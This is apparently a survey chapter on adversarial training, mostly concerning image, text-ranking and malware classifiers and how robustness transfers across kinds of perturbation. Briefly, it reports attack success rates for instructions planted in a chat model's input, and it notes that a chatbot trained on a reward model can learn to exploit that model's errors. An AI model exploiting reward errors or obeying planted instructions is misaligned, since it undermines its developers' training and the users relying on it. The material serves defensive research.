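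Language models can also be trained on perturbations that differ from real attacks. These models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. Embedding-space training uses PGD to perturb these numbers. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) mapped perturbed embeddings back to the nearest tokens and found that the tokens could stay the same even though the embeddings had moved substantially. In those cases, the perturbations matched no edit to the text.

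Such training can still be useful, but it doesn't always beat simpler methods. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of it on a chat model that had to ignore instructions planted in its input. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time with these versions, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text examples.

### Transfer in text scoring models

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured transfer between several kinds of text change. They tested three types of model:

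- A retriever converts a search query and a passage into embeddings and scores the passage by their similarity.
- A reranker reads the query and a passage together, and re-sorts the best results from a retriever.
- A reward model scores a chatbot's response to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train chatbots.

These models give scores instead of classes, but their errors are just as clear-cut. An attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first, or if a response that people rejected outscores the one they preferred.

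Tamber and colleagues trained models on simple edits (misspellings and moved, repeated or deleted words), on word swaps chosen with the model's gradient, on embeddings perturbed by one PGD step within an ℓ2 ball, and on texts with inserted content. For edits, swaps and inserted sentences, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²,

where s is the model's score, x the original text, x′ the altered text and w the strength of training. The penalty is zero unless the alteration raises the score.

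The test attacks searched much more extensively than the training attacks, trying 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. One test attack used swaps generated by a separate language model, and no model had been trained on these swaps. Most searches succeeded, so the table gives the average number of steps they needed, with failures counted as 512. A higher average means a more robust model. The last column gives the share of unrelated sentences that raised a good text's score when inserted into it, so lower is better. All models had medium-strength training.

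| Model | Training | Simple edits, steps | Gradient-guided swaps, steps | Language-model swaps, steps | Inserted sentences, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| | Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| | Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | **178** | 111 | 21.8% |
| | PGD on embeddings | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| | Inserted content | 112 | 52 | 83 | **0.2%** |
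| | All four | **273** | 151 | **116** | 0.3% |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.33% |
| | Simple edits | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.79% |
| | Gradient-guided swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.04% |
| | PGD on embeddings | 148 | 123 | 66 | 1.99% |
| | Inserted content | 163 | 142 | 74 | **0.03%** |
| | All four | **276** | **272** | **83** | **0.03%** |

Training on simple edits or word swaps also protects fairly well against other edits and swaps, including the language-model swaps, but it barely protects the reranker against inserted sentences. Training on inserted content nearly eliminates that weakness but makes the reranker slightly easier to attack with edits and swaps. Inserted sentences raised the retriever's score 31.2% of the time after ordinary training, 28% to 30% after training on edits, swaps or embeddings, and 10.2% after training on inserted content. That training barely changed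 the retriever's resistance to edits and swaps.

For reward models, training on inserted content carried over to edits and swaps better than PGD did. Tamber and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between training strength and robustness, which is 1 if stronger training always gives more robustness. For training on inserted content, it was 0.64 against simple edits, 0.46 against gradient-guided swaps and 0.43 against language-model swaps, compared with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.17 for PGD. Some of this gain may come from almost any extra training on altered text. Tamber and colleagues found that weak training to give paraphrases similar scores was of little use overall, but it raised the number of steps for simple edits from 98 to 158, nearly as many as training on inserted content did.

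PGD training did not reliably reduce the success of inserted-sentence attacks. Against reward models, the attacks succeeded 3.97%, 1.99% and 4.01% of the time after weak, medium and strong PGD training, compared with 2.33% after ordinary training. For the retriever, stronger PGD training was associated with lower attack success (correlation 0.58), but even the strongest setting only lowered the rate from 31.2% to 27.0%.

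A weaker search would have missed much of the remaining vulnerability. Simple edits succeeded against one strongly trained retriever 78.0% of the time with the full search, but only 9.3% of the time with a search limited to 128 steps and fewer candidates.

Robust reward models can also help in training chatbots, because a chatbot trained to maximise a reward model's score can learn to exploit the model's errors, much as an attack does. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model trained on all four kinds of change at medium strength. An AI judge preferred the second chatbot's responses in 46.1% of comparisons and the first's in 39.9%. With a looser limit on how far training could move the chatbot from its starting point, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%.

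The training objective can matter as much as the examples. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) trained three chat models to behave consistently however the same text is split into tokens. This made attacks that use unusual splits less successful on all three. But some versions of the training made two of the models more vulnerable to an attack that changes the text itself.

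### Cheap and realistic training examples

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether developers can train on unrealistic examples instead of realistic ones, which are slow to generate. In their tests, a realistic example took 4.7 times as long to generate as an unrealistic one for text, 7.9 times as long for network traffic and 22,650 times as long for Windows malware. They trained classifiers on equal numbers of each kind and then ran a realistic attack on all of them.

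For text, the unrealistic examples had substituted characters, and the realistic ones had words replaced with synonyms. For botnet traffic (from networks of hijacked computers) and malware, the unrealistic examples came from PGD on the features. The realistic traffic examples obeyed the constraints between features, and the realistic malware examples were altered programs that still worked.

| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
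|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The figures are accuracies under the realistic attack. Training on examples that take little compute to generate worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnet traffic, but it gave only partial protection for text and was nearly useless for malware. Using up to four times as many of these examples brought no lasting gain for text or malware. Training on malware examples that obeyed the known constraints was also not enough, leaving accuracy at 75.8%.

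To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which realistic and unrealistic adversarial examples moved an input. The average cosine similarity was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnet traffic, where both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one network port. It was 0.39 for malware, where the realistic changes were also far larger. But it was about 0.9 for text, even though training on unrealistic examples gave only partial protection there. The synonym examples were more spread out than the misspelled ones, so a similar average direction doesn't guarantee that training covers the same inputs.

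The malware test also differed from the botnet test in ways unrelated to realism. Its classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which gives PGD no gradient to follow, so the team generated the PGD examples on a separate neural network and retrained the forest on them. The botnet detectors were neural networks that trained on new examples throughout. The forest's weaker form of training may explain some of the failure on malware.

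### Realistic examples that cover too little

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained over 1,000 Android detectors and found that realistic examples are not always better for training. They used two realistic attacks, one with full knowledge of the classifier and one that can only query it. They also compared two feature sets, DREBIN (very long and mostly zeros) and RAMDA (shorter and denser). The table shows the robust accuracy they attribute to adversarial training, for neural networks and up to 50 changed features. JSMA, like PGD, changes the features directly.

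| Features | Training examples | Full-knowledge attack | Query-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | PGD | 32.6% | 27.6% |
| | JSMA | 59.3% | **48.4%** |
| | Realistic, full-knowledge | **63.6%** | 0.3% |
| RAMDA | PGD | 47.4% | 59.4% |
| | JSMA | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| | Realistic, query-only | **86.0%** | **84.8%** |

On DREBIN, training on one realistic attack gave almost no protection against the other, but training on unrealistic JSMA examples helped against both. On RAMDA, training on examples from the query-only attack worked best against both attacks. Bostani and colleagues counted how often each feature changed in training and in the attacks, and found that RAMDA training often changed the same features as the attacks. They conclude that robustness with yes/no features depends mainly on this overlap, not on how smooth the decision boundary is.

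Unrealistic examples can also lower performance on unaltered apps. PGD training reduced a linear DREBIN classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, from 86.1% to 72.6%, while training on realistic examples lowered it only to 85.1%. The F1 scores of neural networks on DREBIN did not fall. Bostani and colleagues write that Lucas, Pai and colleagues also found, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, that unrealistic examples can make detectors robust but considerably lower their performance on unaltered files.

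Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a Windows detector that converts each program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18. They could therefore use the same ℓ∞ PGD as in image research and compare it with an attack that changes the program itself but preserves its function. The two middle columns show how often each attack succeeded, so lower values mean a more robust detector.

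| Training | PGD, 8/255 | Program changes | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Program changes | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Neither kind of training reliably protected against the other attack. The drop from 12.9% to 10.2% is smaller than the variation between months. A mismatch in radius matters here too. After PGD training at 2/255, PGD succeeded 3.2% of the time at that radius but 75.9% of the time at 8/255. The program-changing attack rarely succeeded even against the undefended detector, so training had little room to lower its success rate, although the attack beat a different detector over 90% of the time. Many of the pictures that PGD produces may not match any working program, so the 100% in the last row may matter little in practice.

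Training on real program changes also has limits. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained Android detectors on half of the available program changes. This held attack success to 8.7%, but it rose to 91.3% when the attacker could use all of the changes.

### Comparison with image classifiers

Robustness transfers unevenly between kinds of change here, as it does among image changes, but with text and software, training can also fail because the training perturbations may not be ones an attacker can make. An image network trained with ℓ∞ PGD at least withstands many ℓ∞ changes that an attacker can make. In Li and colleagues' detector, PGD training at 8/255 lowered malware detection by almost 13 points and gave no reliable protection against altered programs. Bostani and colleagues' finding about overlapping features also fits the account of linear classifiers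 above, in which training reduces reliance on features that the training attack can easily change.

Robustness within one ℓp ball guarantees at least a little robustness within the others, but a text classifier that withstands every synonym swap may still fail against inserted sentences. Discrete searches for attacks also lack evidence like Mądry and colleagues' test of PGD from many random starts, so measured robustness may overestimate true robustness by more than it does with PGD.

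Adversarial training also affects ordinary performance differently in text models than in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, training at the usual ℓ∞ radius lowers clean accuracy by several points. In Tamber and colleagues' tests of text models, training on all four kinds of change raised the average task score from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, but lowered it from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model.

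## Training on several perturbation sets at once

Tamber and colleagues protected their text models against edits, word swaps and inserted sentences by training on all of them together. Image researchers have tried the same with the three standard distances. An attacker who may use ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 changes can pick any change from the union of three balls, so the objective is the usual one with a larger perturbation set:

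min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ Δ∞ ∪ Δ2 ∪ Δ1} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Searching for δ is the hard part because PGD uses one kind of step and one projection, and each of these three balls needs its own.

### The worst attack or the average attack

Tramèr and Boneh run a separate attack for each ball and combine the results in one of two ways. If L_p is the loss that the ℓp attack reaches on an image, the two training losses are

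MAX = max(L∞, L2, L1),

AVG = (L∞ + L2 + L1) / 3.

MAX updates the weights using only the most harmful of the three altered images, while AVG uses all three.

Suppose the attacks on one image reach losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 1.5, and compare two possible changes to the weights:

| | ℓ∞ loss | ℓ2 loss | ℓ1 loss | MAX | AVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| After change A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.6 |
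| After change B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | **0.5** |

Change A gives a lower MAX loss, while change B gives a lower AVG loss. After A, the correct class has a probability of 0.55 under every attack, so the image is classified correctly under all three. After B, the probability is 0.90 under two of the attacks but only 0.27 under the ℓ1 attack, so the image probably still counts as an error in union accuracy. MAX is therefore closer to what union accuracy measures. Both methods run three attacks on every image, so training takes nearly three times as much computation as it does for one distance.

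### Cheaper ways to cover the union

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected that each of these attacks ignores the other two balls. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) is a single attack that considers all three distances at every step. It computes the gradient once, tries the steepest step v_p for each distance, and projects each result onto the matching ball:

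δ_p = projection of (δ + v_p) onto Δ_p.

MSD then continues from whichever δ_p has the highest loss. For the gradient (6, −3, 2) used earlier, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 steps of size 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would raise the loss by about 0.11, 0.14 and 0.18. If projection changed none of them, MSD would take the ℓ1 step. The step sizes affect which distance dominates training, and Maini and colleagues adjust them to correct an imbalance. MSD takes about twice as much computation as training on one distance. The three steps share one gradient, but testing them takes extra forward passes through the network.

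Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020), picks one distance at random for each batch and runs only the attack for that distance. It takes about as much computation as training on one distance.

Croce and Hein's E-AT also runs one attack per batch, but it leaves out ℓ2 altogether, relying on the convex hull argument. When training starts from random weights, simply alternating between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ works well. For short fine-tuning of an existing robust network, E-AT chooses distance p with probability

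e_p / (e₁ + e∞),

where e_p is a running average of the share of training images that the ℓp attack defeats. If the ℓ1 attack defeats 92% of images and the ℓ∞ attack 52%, E-AT uses ℓ1 for 64% of the batches.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein fine-tuned a ResNet-18 that had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, using each method for three epochs at the usual radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. The results for the fine-tuned models are averages over five runs.

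| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | – |
| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| AVG | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| MAX | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

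Every method raises union accuracy by about 33 to 35 points and lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by about three to five points. The choice of method matters much less, since the best and worst differ by only two points of union accuracy. E-AT matches MAX and takes about a third as long. It also raises ℓ2 accuracy as much as the methods that use ℓ2 attacks.

The methods differ a little more when trained from random weights. MAX reaches 44.0% union accuracy, MSD 43.9%, E-AT 42.4%, SAT 40.4% and AVG 40.1%. The order is reversed for clean accuracy, which rises from 80.4% for MAX to 84.6% for AVG, so MAX's gain in union accuracy is partly offset by a loss on unaltered images.

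Maini and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for MSD. On a ResNet-18, with almost the same radii, union accuracy was 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. MAX may have done poorly because the ℓ1 training attack was weak. If that attack seldom finds the highest loss, MAX seldom trains on ℓ1 changes. The MAX network had only 39.4% ℓ1 accuracy, compared with 53.0% for MSD. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues had to strengthen the ℓ1 attack to make MAX and AVG work reasonably well, using more restarts for MAX and a larger radius for AVG. Even then, union accuracy was 58.4% for MSD, 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG, a gap due largely to gradient masking in the MAX and AVG networks. MSD was also easier to tune. It exceeded 50% union accuracy in about 40% of the settings they tried, whereas MAX exceeded 40% in only a tenth of its settings.

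### Larger networks and ImageNet

E-AT needs so little fine-tuning that Croce and Hein could apply it to large published models. They fine-tuned for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The ImageNet radii were 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1. XCiT-S is a small vision transformer.

| Dataset and network | Original training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 50.9% → 46.0% | 59.4% → 70.1% | 5.0% → 49.2% | 5.0% → 43.4% |
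| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ | 65.6% → 54.3% | 66.9% → 78.2% | 8.1% → 58.3% | 8.1% → 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ2 | 43.1% → 51.9% | 81.7% → 79.2% | 34.6% → 58.8% | 32.4% → 49.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 29.8% → 27.3% | 17.7% → 41.1% | 0.0% → 24.0% | 0.0% → 21.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 25.0% → 26.7% | 40.5% → 41.0% | 14.0% → 25.4% | 13.5% → 23.1% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | ℓ∞ | 41.7% → 36.4% | 45.3% → 51.3% | 2.7% → 28.4% | 2.7% → 26.7% |

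The best network to fine-tune depends on which of the three distances has the lowest accuracy afterward. On CIFAR-10 this is usually ℓ∞, and networks that began with ℓ∞ training end with the highest union accuracy. On ImageNet it is ℓ1, and the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 ends with higher union accuracy than the ℓ∞-trained one, helped by the ℓ1 robustness it already had. SAT gave about two points less union accuracy than E-AT on both ImageNet ResNet-50s. A network with only ordinary training is a poor choice because it ended with low clean accuracy and uncompetitive robustness.

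### The gap to specialised models

A network trained on several perturbation types is usually less robust to each of them than a network trained on that type alone. Tramèr and Boneh turned this into a target for union accuracy. If one network could match every specialist, and its errors overlapped as much as possible, its union accuracy would equal the lowest of the specialists' accuracies. Their networks fall short of that:

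| Perturbation types | Target | MAX | AVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 and ℓ1 7.8 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 and rotation with shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 and rotation with shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 82.9% |

Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 networks show a similar gap at the usual radii. The lowest specialist accuracy is 48.1%, for ℓ∞, and the best union accuracy among networks trained from random weights is 44.0%.

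The perturbation types may truly conflict, as they do in Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1. Alternatively, the network may be too small for all the features it needs, or training may fail to find a solution that exists.

Network size does not look like the main problem. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy in training, so they were large enough to fit the training images, and the shortfall appeared on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they could not find features robust to both types. A bigger network does not close the gap either. For WideResNet-70-16, specialists reach 65.6% on ℓ∞, 81.7% on ℓ2 and 70.2% on ℓ1, so the target is 65.6%. E-AT falls 14.4 points short of it, while the fine-tuned ResNet-18 falls only 5.9 points short of its own target. However, three epochs may be too few for such a large network, as Croce and Hein found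 that longer fine-tuning keeps raising union accuracy.

There is better evidence that training misses available solutions. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, which are easy to detect. A classifier could therefore send images with black edges to a network trained only on rotations and shifts, and all others to a network trained only on ℓ∞ changes. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would give the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, about 77%. Their AVG network, which was trained for that average, reached 73.0%. A conflict between the two perturbation types cannot explain this shortfall, because a classifier with the higher accuracy exists. Nobody has found such a shortcut for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, so a real conflict may explain some of the gap in that case.

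The attacks also tend to succeed on the same images. The MAX network for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 has an average accuracy of 64.1%, only three points above its union accuracy, so it classifies most images correctly under both attacks or under neither. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation.

### Attacks that mix perturbation types

Union accuracy covers only attackers that use one type of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh's affine attack splits the budget between two types, giving a share β to one and 1 − β to the other. To mix rotations and shifts with ℓ∞ changes, it draws a random rotation of up to 30β degrees and a random shift of up to 3β pixels. It then runs an ℓ∞ attack of radius (1 − β)ε on the moved image and keeps the worst result. To mix ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, it updates the two perturbations in turn. The networks below are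 the MAX networks from the previous table.

| Perturbation types | One type per image | Mixtures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing ℓp perturbations adds little, as expected from the convex hull argument, because each perturbation's effect on a linear classifier is proportional to its size. If the full ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the margin by 0.3 and the full ℓ1 perturbation lowers it by 0.5, half of each lowers it by 0.4, less than the full ℓ1 perturbation alone. Deep networks are only roughly linear near an image, which could explain the small drop in the last row.

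Rotations and shifts do not scale in this way. In the data with one strong feature and many weak ones, a shift moves the strong feature to one of N positions, and the attacker picks the most harmful one. If the positions are split into two halves, the most damage possible across all N is no more than the sum of the most damage possible in each half. An attacker limited to half the positions therefore keeps at least half the damage on average, and normally more, and can still add half of the ℓ∞ change. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing is strictly stronger here against any linear classifier that gives every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest. Training on the union of these different types of perturbation can thus leave a classifier exposed to an attacker who combines them.

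### RAMP: aligning the answers to two attacks

When an ℓ∞-trained network starts training on ℓ1 changes, it quickly loses ℓ∞ robustness. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, designed a method to limit this loss. For every image, RAMP generates an adversarial example for each of two distances, q and r. It then selects the images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓq attack, and penalises the difference between the class probabilities p_q and p_r for their two altered versions:

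loss = MAX over the two attacks + λ · KL(p_q, p_r).

With q = ∞ and r = 1, the penalty moves the network's predictions under ℓ1 attacks closer to its correct predictions under ℓ∞ attacks.

Jiang and Singh say they choose the two distances whose balls have the largest volume. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, that rule would give ℓ∞ and ℓ2, because in 3,072 dimensions the ℓ2 ball is larger than the ℓ1 ball. They use ℓ∞ and ℓ1 instead, the more sensible pair because little robustness transfers between them.

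When training starts from random weights, RAMP also uses ordinary training. In every epoch, it trains one copy of the network on unaltered images and another on adversarial examples, then compares how each layer's weights changed. If the angle between the two changes is less than 90 degrees, RAMP multiplies the ordinary change by the cosine of that angle. Otherwise it discards the ordinary change for that layer. It then updates the network's weights by half of what remains of the ordinary change plus half of the adversarial change. This adds little computation, since an ordinary epoch took 6 seconds and an adversarial one took 78.

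Jiang and Singh compared RAMP with E-AT by fine-tuning ℓ∞-trained models and running AutoAttack on all test images:

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, E-AT → RAMP | Union accuracy, E-AT → RAMP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 85.3% → 84.3% | 41.6% → 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (2019) | 89.3% → 89.2% | 47.9% → 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.6% → 90.6% | 51.6% → 53.3% |
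| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.2% → 55.6% | 17.8% → 20.9% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 68.4% → 66.0% | 23.4% → 29.1% |

RAMP outperforms the other methods in every comparison, though it loses more than two points of clean accuracy on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the largest network gains no more than ResNet-50, although Jiang and Singh write that the improvement grows with model size. RAMP's lead on XCiT-S may also be smaller than it looks, because Croce and Hein reported 26.7% for E-AT on that network. When training starts from random weights, RAMP's best union accuracy with ResNet-18 is 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for MAX, and both figures vary by more than half a point between runs.

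### S²O: a penalty on correlated weights

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S²O*, added a penalty to RAMP. They derived an upper bound on a network's robust error on new images that becomes tighter as random variations in the weights become less correlated. Since computing all these correlations would take too much memory, the penalty uses only the signals that enter the last layer. To calculate it, they invert the matrix of average products between these signals, rescale the inverse so that its diagonal entries are 1, and sum the squares of all its entries. For two signals with correlation r and a mean of zero, the sum is 2 + 2r², which is lowest when r = 0. They add 0.3 times this sum to the training loss, once for clean images and once for attacked ones.

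Jin and colleagues tested the combination at two unusual sets of radii, for which Jiang and Singh had published results. The table gives union accuracy for ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights on CIFAR-10:

| Radii | E-AT | MAX | RAMP | RAMP with S²O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 2/255, ℓ2 0.5, ℓ1 12 | 55.4% | 56.4% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1.5, ℓ1 12 | 25.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

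E-AT does badly in the second row, with an ℓ2 accuracy of 25.5%, because the convex hull covers ℓ2 changes only up to about 0.61, far less than 1.5. RAMP's lead over MAX nearly disappears when both methods fine-tune an existing robust network. RAMP's union accuracy is then 60.1% against MAX's 60.0% at the first set of radii, and 36.9% against 36.6% at the second.

The gains from S²O are below one percentage point, and Jin and colleagues don't report how much they vary between runs. In their separate tests of ℓ∞ training, the same penalty weight of 0.3 raised accuracy under PGD from 52.8% to 54.2% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 46.5%. The penalty also reduced overfitting in these tests, narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy under PGD from 9.6 to 5.1 points.

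### Choosing among 21 attacks

MAX and AVG require more computation with every attack added. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains on 21 attacks: the three ℓp attacks, 17 distortions such as JPEG, snow and glitch, and one attack based on a model of human perception. Its method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), runs one attack per batch and treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them.

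The reward R for an attack has two parts. One measures how fast the attack's own loss has been falling over its recent uses. The other gives it credit for changes in the losses of other attacks. Suppose the loss under blur falls from 2.0 to 1.6 between two uses of blur, and JPEG supplied 30% of the batches counted in between. JPEG then receives 0.3 · log(2.0/1.6), or about 0.07, and it would receive a negative amount if the loss had risen. CAS chooses each attack with a probability proportional to its assigned weight times

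exp(10R) + √(2 log N / n),

where n is the number of times CAS has used this attack and N is the total for all attacks. The second term favours neglected attacks. After 1,000 batches, it is 0.83 for an attack used 20 times and 0.37 for one used 100 times.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs with several methods. PCGrad computes all 21 gradients and removes their conflicting parts. The overall average gives half the weight to the three ℓp attacks and half to the other 18. The times are averages over three datasets.

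| Method | Clean accuracy | ℓp attacks, average | Other attacks, average | Overall average | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 84.6% | 53.8% | 49.0% | 51.4% | 40 minutes |
| E-AT, extended to all attacks | 83.6% | 52.9% | 50.1% | 51.5% | 40 minutes |
| CAS | 85.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% | 51.8% | 40 minutes |
| AVG | 84.6% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% | 13.1 hours |
| PCGrad | 84.4% | 53.8% | 50.4% | 52.1% | 13.3 hours |

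Running one attack per batch gives almost the same robustness as running all 21, in about a twentieth of the time. The rule for choosing the attack makes little difference on CIFAR-10, where CAS beats random choice by 0.4 points overall, about as much as results vary between runs. Its lead is larger on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, at 57.8% against 55.9%. These figures are averages over attacks, so they do not measure the share of images classified correctly under all 21. That share may be far lower than the average, as it was for Dai and colleagues' networks, which averaged over 40% against 12 attacks but had a union accuracy near zero.

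### Certified training for several distances

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, trained networks whose robustness can be certified under several distance measures at once. Their framework, CURE, uses interval bound propagation, which starts with a lower and an upper limit for every input value and computes the resulting limits layer by layer, up to the logits. If the lower limit on the correct class's logit is above the upper limit on every other class's, no change within the input limits can cause an error. Limits for a whole ball are usually too loose to train on, so CURE runs an attack inside a slightly smaller ball and propagates limits only for a tiny box around the result. A separate verifier then certifies the trained network.

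CURE trains on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes. Its Joint version adds the two losses, Max takes the larger, and Random applies each distance to half of the batch. Two further versions follow from splitting the union error into two parts:

union error = error under the more harmful attack + share of inputs that only the other attack defeats.

For the ten images in the earlier example of union accuracy, this gives 40% + 20% = 60%. To reduce the second part, the Scratch version adds a penalty like RAMP's. For images whose limits already guarantee the right answer under one distance, the penalty aligns the differences between the logit limits for the two distances. Scratch also incorporates parts of ordinary training, as RAMP does. The Finetune version applies the alignment penalty to a network already trained for ℓ∞ certificates.

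The table gives certified accuracies. The union also includes ℓ1 perturbations. The radii for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, respectively, are 8/255, 0.5 and 1 for CIFAR-10; 0.3, 1 and 2 for MNIST; and 1/255, 36/255 and 72/255 for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, union | MNIST, union | Tiny-ImageNet, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% | 12.9% |
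| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Joint | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 21.4% | 50.3% | 18.8% |
| Max | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 16.8% | 46.5% | 18.2% |
| Random | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 24.0% | 50.3% | **23.5%** |
| Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 26.3% | **70.5%** | 22.4% |
| Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | **29.3%** | 63.2% | 16.6% |

Certified robustness barely transfers between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, although accuracy under attack transfers fairly well. The verifier's limits may explain some of the difference. Training on both norms helps on every dataset, but adding the alignment penalty does not always improve results further. On Tiny-ImageNet, the Random version beats both versions that use the penalty, with half the computation of Joint or Max.

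Training on several perturbation sets still reduces accuracy substantially. The network with the best certified union accuracy on CIFAR-10 classifies only 40.2% of unaltered images correctly, and its certificates cover only a twelfth of the usual ℓ1 radius. RAMP's ResNet-18 has 81.2% clean accuracy and 44.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ1 radius of 12, but the latter figure is not certified, so a stronger attack could lower it.

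## Improving robustness to perturbations not used in training

Training on several perturbation sets protects mainly against attacks the developer already knows about. To defend against other attacks, researchers have trained on a single set that includes many kinds of change, or penalised models whose outputs change too much when the input changes.

### A distance based on human perception

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) defines the ideal set of training perturbations as every change that people cannot see. Nobody can compute that set, so the paper approximates it with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), an existing measure of how different two images look.

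LPIPS compares a network's responses to the two images. Each layer of an image network outputs a list of numbers for every position in a grid. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in that layer, and joins the results from all layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

An ℓ∞ ball that included warped and recoloured images would be too large to train on. Under LPIPS, different kinds of changes that are equally noticeable have much more similar distances than under ℓ∞, so one moderate radius can cover them.

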